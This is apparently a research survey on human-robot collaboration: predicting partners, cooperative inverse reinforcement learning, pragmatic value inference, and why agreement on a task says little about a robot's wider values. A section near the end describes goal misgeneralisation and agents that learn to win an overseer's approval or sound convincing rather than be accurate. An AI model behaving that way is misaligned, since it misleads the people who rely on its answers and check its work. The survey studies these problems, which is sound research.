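### Predicting what a collaborator thinks

A model might predict people well but be a poor partner, or predict them poorly but be a good one. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested only prediction. Its dataset, ALMANAC, records 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, in which a Guide has a map with a route on it and a Follower has to draw that route on a map without one. The two can communicate only through typed messages.

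The dataset is unusual because it includes people's explanations of their own thinking. They stopped three times during the task to describe what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and the reasons for their own actions. Afterwards, they labelled every message and pen stroke in the same terms. This produced 2,987 actions with a record of the thinking behind them, though people may have made their reasons sound clearer in hindsight than they were at the time.

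In some pairs, the Guide could watch the Follower draw. These pairs more often reported that they understood each other, but their routes were no more accurate than those of the other pairs (65 per cent against 67 per cent). A feeling of shared understanding is weak evidence that a team is doing the task correctly.

The researchers then asked language models to predict what each person would do and think next. GPT-5.5 was best at predicting the type of action a Follower would take, such as drawing, erasing or sending a message, scoring 56 per cent when the Guide could see the drawing and 59 per cent otherwise. Both scores rose by only two points when the researchers also gave it the Follower's account of their thinking. Either the model made little use of that information or the labels, such as "clear on what to do", were too broad to help.

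Models did better at predicting what Followers thought. GPT-5.5 chose the right label for a Follower's view of their partner's intent 75 per cent of the time with a visible drawing and 70 per cent without. But a program that always answered "Understood and aligned" would also be right fairly often, because that answer made up about 65 per cent of those labels in an average test session, counting both roles. The models also received the person's earlier labels, which a robot in the middle of a job would not have.

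People's private reasons were the hardest to predict. For Guides, models chose the right label for the reason behind an action at most 33 per cent of the time. For Followers, a small model trained on other ALMANAC sessions reached 65 and 70 per cent, compared with 60 and 59 per cent for GPT-5.5. A Follower is usually carrying out an instruction written in the messages, whereas a Guide is planning a route and judging the Follower's progress, and types only some of those thoughts.

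The models in this study predicted how people behave with other people, but none of them worked with anyone. People may write quite differently to a machine.

### Which achievement each experiment tested

| Experiment | Scoring with a stranger | Predicting the stranger | Adjusting as the stranger adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as a separate measure | Informal observation only |
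| Strouse and colleagues | Yes | No | Indirectly, from movement and preferences |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | No | Participants' ratings |
| Jha and colleagues | Yes | No | Participants' ratings and collisions |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, over four puzzles |
| ALMANAC, by Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

The most direct evidence in the last column comes from the smallest study with a live AI partner, and it is mostly negative. Ratings are a reasonable measure of whether people like working with an agent, but a poor measure of which partner changed, because a person who has learned to stay out of an agent's way may come to find it very accommodating.

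### From a grid to a physical robot

Jha and colleagues trained each agent for three billion steps, which takes about five hours at their simulator's top speed. Strouse and colleagues' participants played at five steps a second, and at that pace three billion steps would take 19 years of continuous play. A physical robot therefore has to do nearly all of its practice in simulation and then cope with whatever the simulation left out.

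Overcooked is much simpler than a real kitchen. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, each has six possible actions, and neither ever drops an onion by accident. Collisions only delay them briefly. In a real kitchen, a cook might be carrying hot soup, so an agent that bumps into people less often would be the better choice even if it served fewer meals. Methods may therefore rank differently on a robot than they do by Overcooked score.

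Small physical differences can also make a robot's learned behaviour fail. The air-hockey robot, for example, failed against people's less exact shots. People can become too used to one partner as well. Those who practised the ball-and-maze game became good partners for one particular robot, much as a self-play agent becomes a good partner for itself.

More encouragingly, the tower-building robot and MICoBot, the household robot that negotiates over chores, both revised their estimates of a new person as they worked together, so this kind of inference can run on physical robots. It is less clear how much the inference helps, since MICoBot did almost as well in simulation without it.

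Practice in many settings seems the idea most likely to carry over to physical robots. Engineers already vary friction, lighting and weight in simulation so that a single robot can cope with the real world, and they could vary the table, the doorway and the partner's strength in the same way. But Jha and colleagues' kitchens all share one reward function, so an agent could train in every one of them without meeting a partner who wants something other than soup.

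## Can a team agree on values the robot does not know at the start?

A robot that starts out uncertain about what a person values can learn some of it from what they do, and more if the person acts partly to teach it. In experiments, robots have learned how people weigh a few competing goals, but in every experiment the designers chose what the robot could learn about. People trusted a robot more when it acted on what it had learned, but only if it had started without a good guess about their values. The evidence on team performance is mixed.

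HERB cannot learn this way because its designers fixed its scores in advance. If HERB were uncertain about those scores, a push in the opposite direction would be evidence that the other finish is better for this person.

### A reward function that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game. The reward function, R(x, a_R, a_H; θ), depends on θ, a number or list of numbers representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only probabilities over its possible values. Both partners act and receive the same reward.

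Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has two drawbacks here. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot aims to raise the person's reward, so it would bring them the coffee. The ordinary method also assumes that people act as if no robot were learning from them. Someone who acts this way makes coffee as efficiently as possible and never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

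In the game, both partners lose points because of what the robot does not know. The person therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, even though the designers added no reward for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a team that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

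If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
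|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by choosing the less efficient action but gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. This is worthwhile when the resulting total of 51 is more than the 92 × (1 − θ) from making only staples, so θ must be above about 0.446. The same reasoning for paperclips gives an upper limit of about 0.554. Someone with a θ of 0.3 should make only staples, because the robot will draw the right conclusion anyway.

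In simulations with 500 random reward functions, robots also learned more from a route chosen to teach them than from the most rewarding route. The teaching route visited several good places, while the other went straight to the best one and stayed there. Robots learned best when they assumed that people make some mistakes. If a robot assumes that people move at random, it can learn nothing from their route. If it assumes that they are perfect, many different reward functions predict the same route, so the person can't show which one is right.

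The best joint plan also depends on the partners agreeing beforehand on what each action will mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The game also assumes that people know exactly what is good for them. The newcomer wants to get the table out of the room but does not know that HERB's sensor has to face the door. A robot that took every push as an informed preference would learn the wrong scores.

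Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to consider everything the robot might come to believe about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. Early examples still had only about ten possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to a task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions.

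### What the person could have done instead

People often learn from what someone did not say. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a person who likes "warm" coffee presumably does not like it hot, or they would have said "hot". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to actions. In its model, a "pedagogic" person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a "pragmatic" robot interprets the actions with this in mind. A "literal" robot assumes that the person is only trying to do the task.

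Suppose a person wants to make soup, but the robot initially thinks they probably want salad. Salad needs spinach and soup does not. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot, unlike a literal one, infers from this that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach.

The robot's model of the person resembles the one used earlier to infer a goal from movement:

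P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(x, b, a_R, a_H; θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect after an action, including the benefit of changing the robot's belief, b. The earlier score measured only how close a step brought the person to a goal. As before, β sets how reliably the person chooses good actions.

This makes the problem circular. The value of waiting depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on who would choose to wait. Fisac and colleagues solve it by finding choices and interpretations that fit each other. In simulations with four recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

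| How reliably the simulated person chose | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot has a large advantage unless the person is very erratic. But these simulated people reasoned exactly as the robot assumed, and real people may not. There is also more than one workable set of meanings. If a person has a red button and a blue button, pressing red could mean "fetch the red object" or, less naturally, "fetch the blue one". Either meaning works if both partners use it, so even a robot that reasons perfectly needs a shared convention.

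### When the robot is wrong about how people teach

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse.

In one example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally short. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is not trying to teach will take either route, while a teacher will walk on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

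Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one-half that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one-third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking to work, the pragmatic robot has become certain, on almost no evidence, that grass is forbidden.

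Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where both partners receive the same reward. They rank the four possible pairs by how well they do:

1. a teaching person with a pragmatic robot;
2. a teaching person with a literal robot;
3. a literal person with a literal robot;
4. a literal person with a pragmatic robot.

Any two neighbouring pairs may tie. The proof uses only three facts: the pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, and the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person.

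They then tested the robots on recordings of 60 people moving around a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so the robot had to choose between eight possible rules. Some people played only for themselves, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one, even with people who were trying to teach.

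One reason is that people differ. The teacher model fitted only 70 per cent of the people who were supposed to be teaching, and the rest looked more like people playing for themselves. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* reports similar differences among experts. Commercial pilots flew the same task so differently that training a separate policy on each pilot was more practical than pooling their data.

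But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot still identified the rule 90 per cent of the time, more often than the literal robot. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

A model that predicts people's actions more accurately can be worse for working out what they want. Milli and Dragan show this with nine made-up observations. In three of them, the person takes an action that fits either of two objectives; one of these people has the first objective and two have the second. A model that treats the action as equally likely under both objectives predicts the nine observations better, but leaves the robot at 50–50 between the objectives in those three cases. A less accurate model that links the action to the second objective is slightly better at identifying what people want.

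Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot with an example in which a literal robot cannot be corrected. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third block, then the robot adds the last one. The low shape needs both added blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the person wants the low shape. The person does want it, and puts their block at the side. Half the people who wanted the tall shape would do the same, so the probability rises only to one-third, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person puts their own block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so the team builds the tall shape either way.

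A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. Starting on top is no worse for someone who wants the tall shape, so the first block can show which shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint plan in tasks like this one, though not in general.

Their result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's. If one person in five wants the low shape, the literal robot fails that fifth, while the pragmatic robot fails nobody who knows the signals. But if people who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, the pragmatic robot fails 40 per cent of all people. It does better than the literal robot only if more than three-quarters of the people who want the tall shape start on top. However, people the pragmatic robot has failed can start on top next time, while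 people who want the low shape can do nothing to correct the literal robot in that position. The study had no human participants, so nobody has tested whether people would notice this.

### Learning from yes and no

Yuan and colleagues tested a pragmatic learner with people in the Scout Exploration Game. Three simulated robot scouts have to find a safe path across a 400-tile map, seeing only the tiles near them. A human commander cannot move the scouts but knows how much each of four goals matters: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The weights add up to 100 per cent, and the scouts start by assuming 25 per cent for each goal.

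In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. If the commander rejects the route, the scout makes a new plan without asking again, so the commander cannot steer it by rejecting one route after another until it proposes the right one.

The scouts learn from the answers in two stages:

- They assume that people accept routes that serve their goals. Accepting a route towards a half-explored device, for example, raises the weight on investigating devices and lowers the others. The size of the change depends on how far the answer differed from what the scouts had predicted.
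- They then compare the answers with the others the commander could have given. With three proposals, there are eight possible combinations. The scouts assume that the commander chose the one that would bring their estimate closest to the true weights, and adjust the estimate further in that direction.

The scouts always propose the route that looks best under their current estimate. A more unusual route might produce a more informative answer, but the researchers worried that it would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the best route also shows the commander where the scouts' estimate is wrong. If all three ignore the devices, the commander can see that they give the devices too little weight.

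The results cover 135 students, 45 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason for each route, such as that it was among the best for saving time. The third got a full explanation of each route's expected gains and losses, and of how the scouts' weights had changed. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups.

| Measure | Routes only | Brief reason | Full explanation |
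|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When people's estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% through the game | Halfway through |
| Average length of game | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The match is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. If none of the four goals tie, a score of 0.5 means the scouts put about 75 per cent of the six pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.2 means about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

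The scouts' explanations therefore helped the scouts themselves learn. People who knew why a scout had proposed a route seem to have given more useful answers. Full explanations did not improve the scouts' learning significantly over brief ones, perhaps because a commander who gives only three yes-or-no answers does not need much detail. Full explanations did help people work out what weights the scouts were using, but the games took about ten minutes longer.

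The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts, which always reached their destination in the end. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance for future work.

The "values" in this experiment are weights on a short list of goals that the designers supplied. The software assigned each commander one of seven sets of weights as a mission. A commander who cared about damage to the scouts had no way to tell them. The correlation also compares only the order of the goals. Scouts that gave saving time a weight of 40 per cent would get the same score as scouts that gave it 90 per cent, if the other goals stayed in the same order, but they might take very different routes.

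Yuan and colleagues call the process two-way because the scouts learn the person's weights while the person learns what the scouts have inferred. The person's weights never change, so both sides are working to understand one partner's values rather than reaching a compromise between different values.

### Robots that adopt a person's trade-offs

Bhat let participants use their own preferences. In a simulated town, each participant searched 40 sites for gunmen, and a robot advised them at each site whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to arrive, but participants who met a gunman without it lost 5 health points. Before each mission, they used a slider to set how they balanced saving time against protecting their health.

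Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. The first assumed that the person's weights matched its own. The second learned the person's weights and used them to predict the person's choices and trust, but kept its own weights when choosing its advice. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. The second version is useful because it separates the effect of knowing what someone wants from the effect of acting on it.

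In one experiment, with 30 people, the robots started with a good guess based on earlier participants. In another, with 24 people, they initially treated every balance of health and time as equally likely.

| Measure | Starting guess | Assumed the same weights | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Good | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | Good | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
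| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Good | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | Good | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | None | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | None | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | None | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | None | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robots had no good starting guess at a person's weights, people trusted the one that adopted their weights significantly more than either of the others. They also followed more of its advice, were more willing to rely on it and reported less frustration. Learning a person's weights without acting on them brought almost no benefit.

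When the robot started with a good guess of people's values, the only significant difference favored the robot that never learned, which people were more willing to rely on than the adopting robot. Bhat suggests that the adopting robot's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable, which is plausible but untested. The good guess may have mattered more than adapting. Even the robot that never learned earned more trust with a good guess than the adopting robot did without one, though the two experiments used different people. All the participants were students at one university, so the same guess might have been much worse for anyone else.

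Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the score used each person's own weights. People could see the chance of a threat and usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever the robot advised. The adopting robot mostly learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. This made the work feel easier, but the extra trust does not show that the advice was better.

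A mistaken model of someone's values can still hurt performance. An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired cautious and risk-seeking people with robots that either modelled their attitude to risk correctly or assumed the opposite. The wrong assumption significantly lowered the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed, with both simulated and real people. This result may differ from Bhat's because these robots took actions themselves, while Bhat's only gave advice.

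*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the same 24 people, so it is not independent confirmation. Its new evidence comes from simulations. In these, a mismatch in weights damaged trust mainly when threats were common, and trust stayed high when threats were rare, even with a badly matched robot.

Matching weights did not guarantee trust either. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, the robot kept recommending the vehicle for buildings that often turned out to be empty, and the person lost trust in it for wasting time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that a robot should perhaps match people only partly. But the simulation assumes that people judge advice by its outcome, and a cautious person might well be glad of the vehicle even when the building was empty.

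### Does the learning go both ways?

Work on two-way learning has grown, but much of it does not involve people. *Co-Alignment* (2025) argues that people and AI systems should both adapt, and reports large gains in tests that used software in place of people. The paper calls for studies with human participants.

The original assistance game requires the person and the assistant to agree beforehand on what each action means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses this weakness by giving each of them a learning method, so that they can develop a good joint plan over repeated rounds. The mathematical guarantee depends on both using these methods, but a person may learn in some other way.

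The more practical advances with people have come from robots that ask better questions. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes software that asks a person which outcomes they prefer while it learns which control settings produce those outcomes for them. The software uses what it learns from both to choose its next question and the final settings.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with things that people care about but forget to show. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether they don't mind about the laptop or were not thinking about it. In the researchers' model, the probability of a movement, τ, is

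P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures one feature of the movement (such as distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect, so indifference and inattention produce the same behaviour.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks them to demonstrate again with this in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to what they show about that distance.

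Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. For comparison, they also gave new demonstrations either without guidance or after watching the robot perform the task with what it had learned so far. The researchers scored the learned reward functions on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test movements. Demonstrations after an explanation raised the score by 0.021, while those without guidance lowered it by 0.018 and those after watching the robot lowered it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small.

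The conditions were also favourable. The researchers had told everyone to care about all four features, so no one was indifferent to any of them, and the robot always named the right feature in its explanation. A robot in someone's home would sometimes ask about the wrong feature. It could also ask only about features already on its list, so if nobody had included the laptop, the robot could not find out that the laptop mattered.

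## What does agreement on a task show about alignment beyond it?

Once a person and a robot have settled on one plan, each can predict the other and the plan works. If the robot has been learning from the person, it may also have learned something about what that person wants from the job. But robots with very different objectives can behave identically until they face a situation that never came up in the task, so agreement on the task is weak evidence about what a robot will do in such a situation. A robot may not need to share all of a person's values to be a good teammate, but it does need some that the task may never test, such as not hurting bystanders.

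### What convergence does show

Suppose HERB and the newcomer have carried fifty tables and now turn each one smoothly. They must be predicting each other's pushes well enough to avoid a standoff, and their plan must be good enough to get the table out of the room.

Whether agreement also reveals a preference depends on the robot's design. HERB's designers fixed its scores, so a smooth turn may only mean that one partner gave way, as the joystick-controlled arm did to avoid a penalty. Cross-trained robots, and the scouts that learned a commander's priorities, change their objectives in response to what people do. When such a robot starts doing what its partner wants, it has probably learned something about that person's preferences, but only about the choices the task offered. Even then, people who had cross-trained with a robot did not feel significantly more strongly than others that they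 and the robot had worked towards agreed goals.

People and robots face the same difficulty when they try to work out each other's objectives by watching. An engineer can open HERB's software and read its scores, but a robot controlled by a trained neural network may have no list of scores to read.

### A bystander in the doorway

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of ways for robots to show where they are about to move, defines a bystander as someone who shares the robot's space but not its task or goal. Suppose a robot carries tables with a partner and tries to keep this total as low as possible:

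cost = seconds taken + partner's discomfort + w × close passes

A close pass means squeezing the table past a bystander, and w is the weight the robot gives to bystanders' safety. The robot has three plans for getting through a door:

| Plan | Seconds | Discomfort | Cost if the doorway is empty | Cost if someone is standing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through (two close passes) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16 + 2w |
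| Go steadily (one close pass) | 14 | 1 | 15 | 15 + w |
| Wait for ten seconds, then go steadily (no close passes) | 24 | 2 | 26 | 26 |

Nobody stands in the doorway during training, so the robot moves steadily whether the weight w is 0, 5, 20 or 1,000. Its partner learns to expect this and may like it. Even a negative weight, which would reward the robot for close passes, produces the same behaviour.

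More practice does not help. Suppose an observer thinks a weight of 0 and a weight of 20 are equally likely. The robot would handle each table the same way under either weight, so after a thousand tables the observer would still think them equally likely.

Training does show something about how the robot weighs comfort, because the task offered a choice between comfort and speed. If each point of discomfort counted c instead of 1, going steadily would beat rushing only when 14 + c is less than 10 + 6c, so the robot's choice to go steadily means c must be above 0.8.

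Then someone stops in the doorway. A robot with a weight of 5 goes ahead, because going has a cost of 20 and waiting has a cost of 26. A robot with a weight of 20 waits, because going would have a cost of 35. The robot waits if its weight is above 11, goes ahead if it is between −1 and 11, and rushes if it is below −1. The partner's mental model of the robot was accurate for every table so far, but it did not include this weight, which now determines what the robot does.

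Most engineers would add a rule against hitting people, so this gap is easy to close once someone has thought of it. It is harder to anticipate everything else a person might care about, such as noise late at night or a gouged door frame.

### Which objectives can behaviour rule out?

Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls it degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. The robot then has a single reward function to use, but it may not be the person's actual one.

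*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much uncertainty about the reward function remains after different kinds of evidence. It groups the reward functions that would produce the same evidence, then checks whether the functions in a group would also lead to the same result in the intended use. If the robot will only carry tables through empty doorways, every weight on safety leads to the same behaviour, so nobody needs to know which is right. The uncertainty becomes a problem when the robot moves to a busier building, where different weights can lead to different behaviour.

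One finding is that observing someone who always acts optimally places almost no constraint on the reward in situations that person never enters. The main restriction is that the reward must not make entering those situations better than what the person did.

A change in the odds can be enough to cause trouble, even if every outcome has occurred before. Suppose that on a dry floor, nine pushes in ten take the table cleanly through the door and one scrapes the frame. On a wet floor, half of them scrape it. Here are three ways to score the outcomes:

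| Score for a clean pass | Score for a scrape | Average on a dry floor | Average on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 17 | 8 | 12 |

On the dry floor, all three make a push worth 8, so they lead to the same behaviour. On the wet floor, a robot with the top row's scores has good reason to look for another route, while a robot with the bottom row's scores gains from the extra scrapes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of an action's outcomes change, the actions can be given any values by some reward function that still fits all the earlier evidence. The proof requires scores that depend on how an action turns out, as these do.

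Asking people to compare behaviours can rule out more possible reward functions than watching people act. In theory, enough comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, including foolish ones, determine the reward for everything that can happen in a setting. They do not determine the reward for things that cannot happen there, such as passing close to a person in an empty building. These results also assume unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow a mathematically convenient pattern, while real data is limited and messier.

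### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent can learn the wrong goal and still pursue it well, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour in training, just as safety weights of 0 and 20 do in an empty doorway.

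*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks more carefully whether agents are pursuing a different goal or have simply become incompetent. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had more than it could use. Agents that did badly at the intended goal tended to do well at collecting keys, which suggests they had kept their skills.

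The paper's remedy is to train agents to minimise their worst shortfall across all the levels they might face. This gives extra weight to levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, even if those levels are rare. It cannot help if the designers include no such levels.

The ambiguity remains even when the feedback is accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from an engineer's labels for computer code, all of them correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code is designed to fool the engineer. Similarly, a robot that learns from its partner's approval could learn to do what the partner will approve of, which is not always what is good for the partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from question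 answering, where feedback made AI systems' answers more convincing to people but not more accurate.

These examples involve software, so they show that the problem is real without showing how often it would affect a robot carrying tables.

A robot can also do the wrong thing with the right objective, because its picture of the world is wrong. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. From their figures, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take another drug that changes their blood pressure. Two explanations of how the treatments work fit the existing records equally well, but they lead to opposite choices:

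| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| All the existing records | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, if one explanation is right | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, if the other is right | 80% | 40% |

The system's goal is known and stays the same, but nobody can tell from its past choices which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when an observer can rule out an action in a new setting. The observer can usually rule out more if the new condition was common in training, and nothing as the condition becomes vanishingly rare, like a person in our doorway. They also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone how much harm a system expects to cause. A robot that squeezes past someone may give their safety little weight, or it may not have detected them. HERB senses only what is in front of it, so it could easily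 back into a person it would otherwise have avoided. A second sensor might prevent this, but better scores would not.

### Sharing a plan without sharing reasons

People who work together can also agree on a plan for reasons that would pull them apart later. The philosopher Michael Bratman has spent decades analysing what it takes for people to act together, as opposed to merely acting at the same time. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out conditions that he considers sufficient for a shared intention. For two people carrying a table, they would be roughly these:

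- Each intends that the two of them carry the table out.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and not by dragging the other along.
- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other.
- Each will keep to the intention, other things being equal, as long as the other does and no longer.
- All of this is more or less out in the open.

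None of the conditions is about why the two people want the table moved. One might want space for a party while the other is being paid by the hour. They can cooperate fully, but if the party is cancelled, one will want to stop and the other may be happy to continue, which nobody could have predicted from how well they carried the table.

Some philosophers think shared activity requires more than agreement on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* cites Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves, and Raimo Tuomela, whose later theory requires reasons that the whole group shares. The entry also gives a good counterexample: legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable. But it suggests that an activity may stop being shared if one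 person takes part to manipulate the other.

Bratman seems right about ordinary cooperation. The dispute matters less for robots than it might appear, because even if both partners had the same reason for moving the table, that would not determine what either would do about a bystander. How well two partners work together is no evidence of how they treat everyone else, and Bratman also points out that people can share an intention to do something immoral.

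HERB may not meet Bratman's conditions, because its planner only compares expected scores and has no commitment to the joint activity as such. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so HERB and its partner may still be acting together. Even so, a smooth turn is not enough to show that they share an intention, let alone values.

### What a robot misses by watching people

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that a robot cannot learn to act ethically just by inferring rewards from what people do. People judge an action by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms that apply and what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, one person may respond to someone in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding their hand. Both are following the same norm, although they behave differently.

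The reverse also happens. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a simulated shopper can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 dollars to the shopper, and being caught stealing costs 100. Buying gains 30 dollars, while stealing gains, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so a shopper who cares only about gain will steal if that chance is below 30 per cent. Arnold and colleagues use the example to show that a robot that learns from thieves will learn to steal. It also shows how incentives can hide a person's values. If the chance of being caught is 40 per cent, the selfish shopper pays, just as an honest one would, but would steal if the chance fell below 30 per cent.

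Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose two people who share a workshop take turns going first through a narrow door. A score based only on where everyone is standing will favour the same person every time, so it will be wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove this for a small example with the same structure. Designers could add the history to the robot's description of the situation, but something other than reward inference would have to decide which parts of the history matter.

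They propose giving the robot explicit norms and letting it maximise its reward only among the actions that comply. This suits the doorway case well, because a rule such as "do not move the table while someone is in the doorway" covers a situation that training never included, and people can inspect the rule and object to it. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) develop a version of this idea in which a separate reasoning module blocks or penalises forbidden actions, and they base their explanations of the agent's behaviour on that module.

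Someone still has to think of the rule, and following it to the letter can be absurd. For example, a robot might wait for a person to leave the doorway when that person is holding the door open for the table. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot needs common-sense reasoning as well as data to understand what a norm is for.

### Does a teammate need to share your values?

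*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should meet the standards of that role and does not have to match everything the person prefers. Similarly, you can hire an excellent removal worker without knowing their politics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think much existing training works this way in practice. When researchers ask people how well a robot achieved its goal, they judge it as a robot doing that job. A reward function learned from their answers may be a reasonable guide within the job but is unlikely to hold outside it.

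This is a strong reply for a robot with a narrow job. HERB does not need a view on its partner's life outside the task. But a removal worker who knocks over a passer-by has failed at the job, however well they got on with the customer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that a good assistant respects other people's values and might refuse to harm them. Role-based standards leave much less to check, but they still require checking how the robot treats bystanders.

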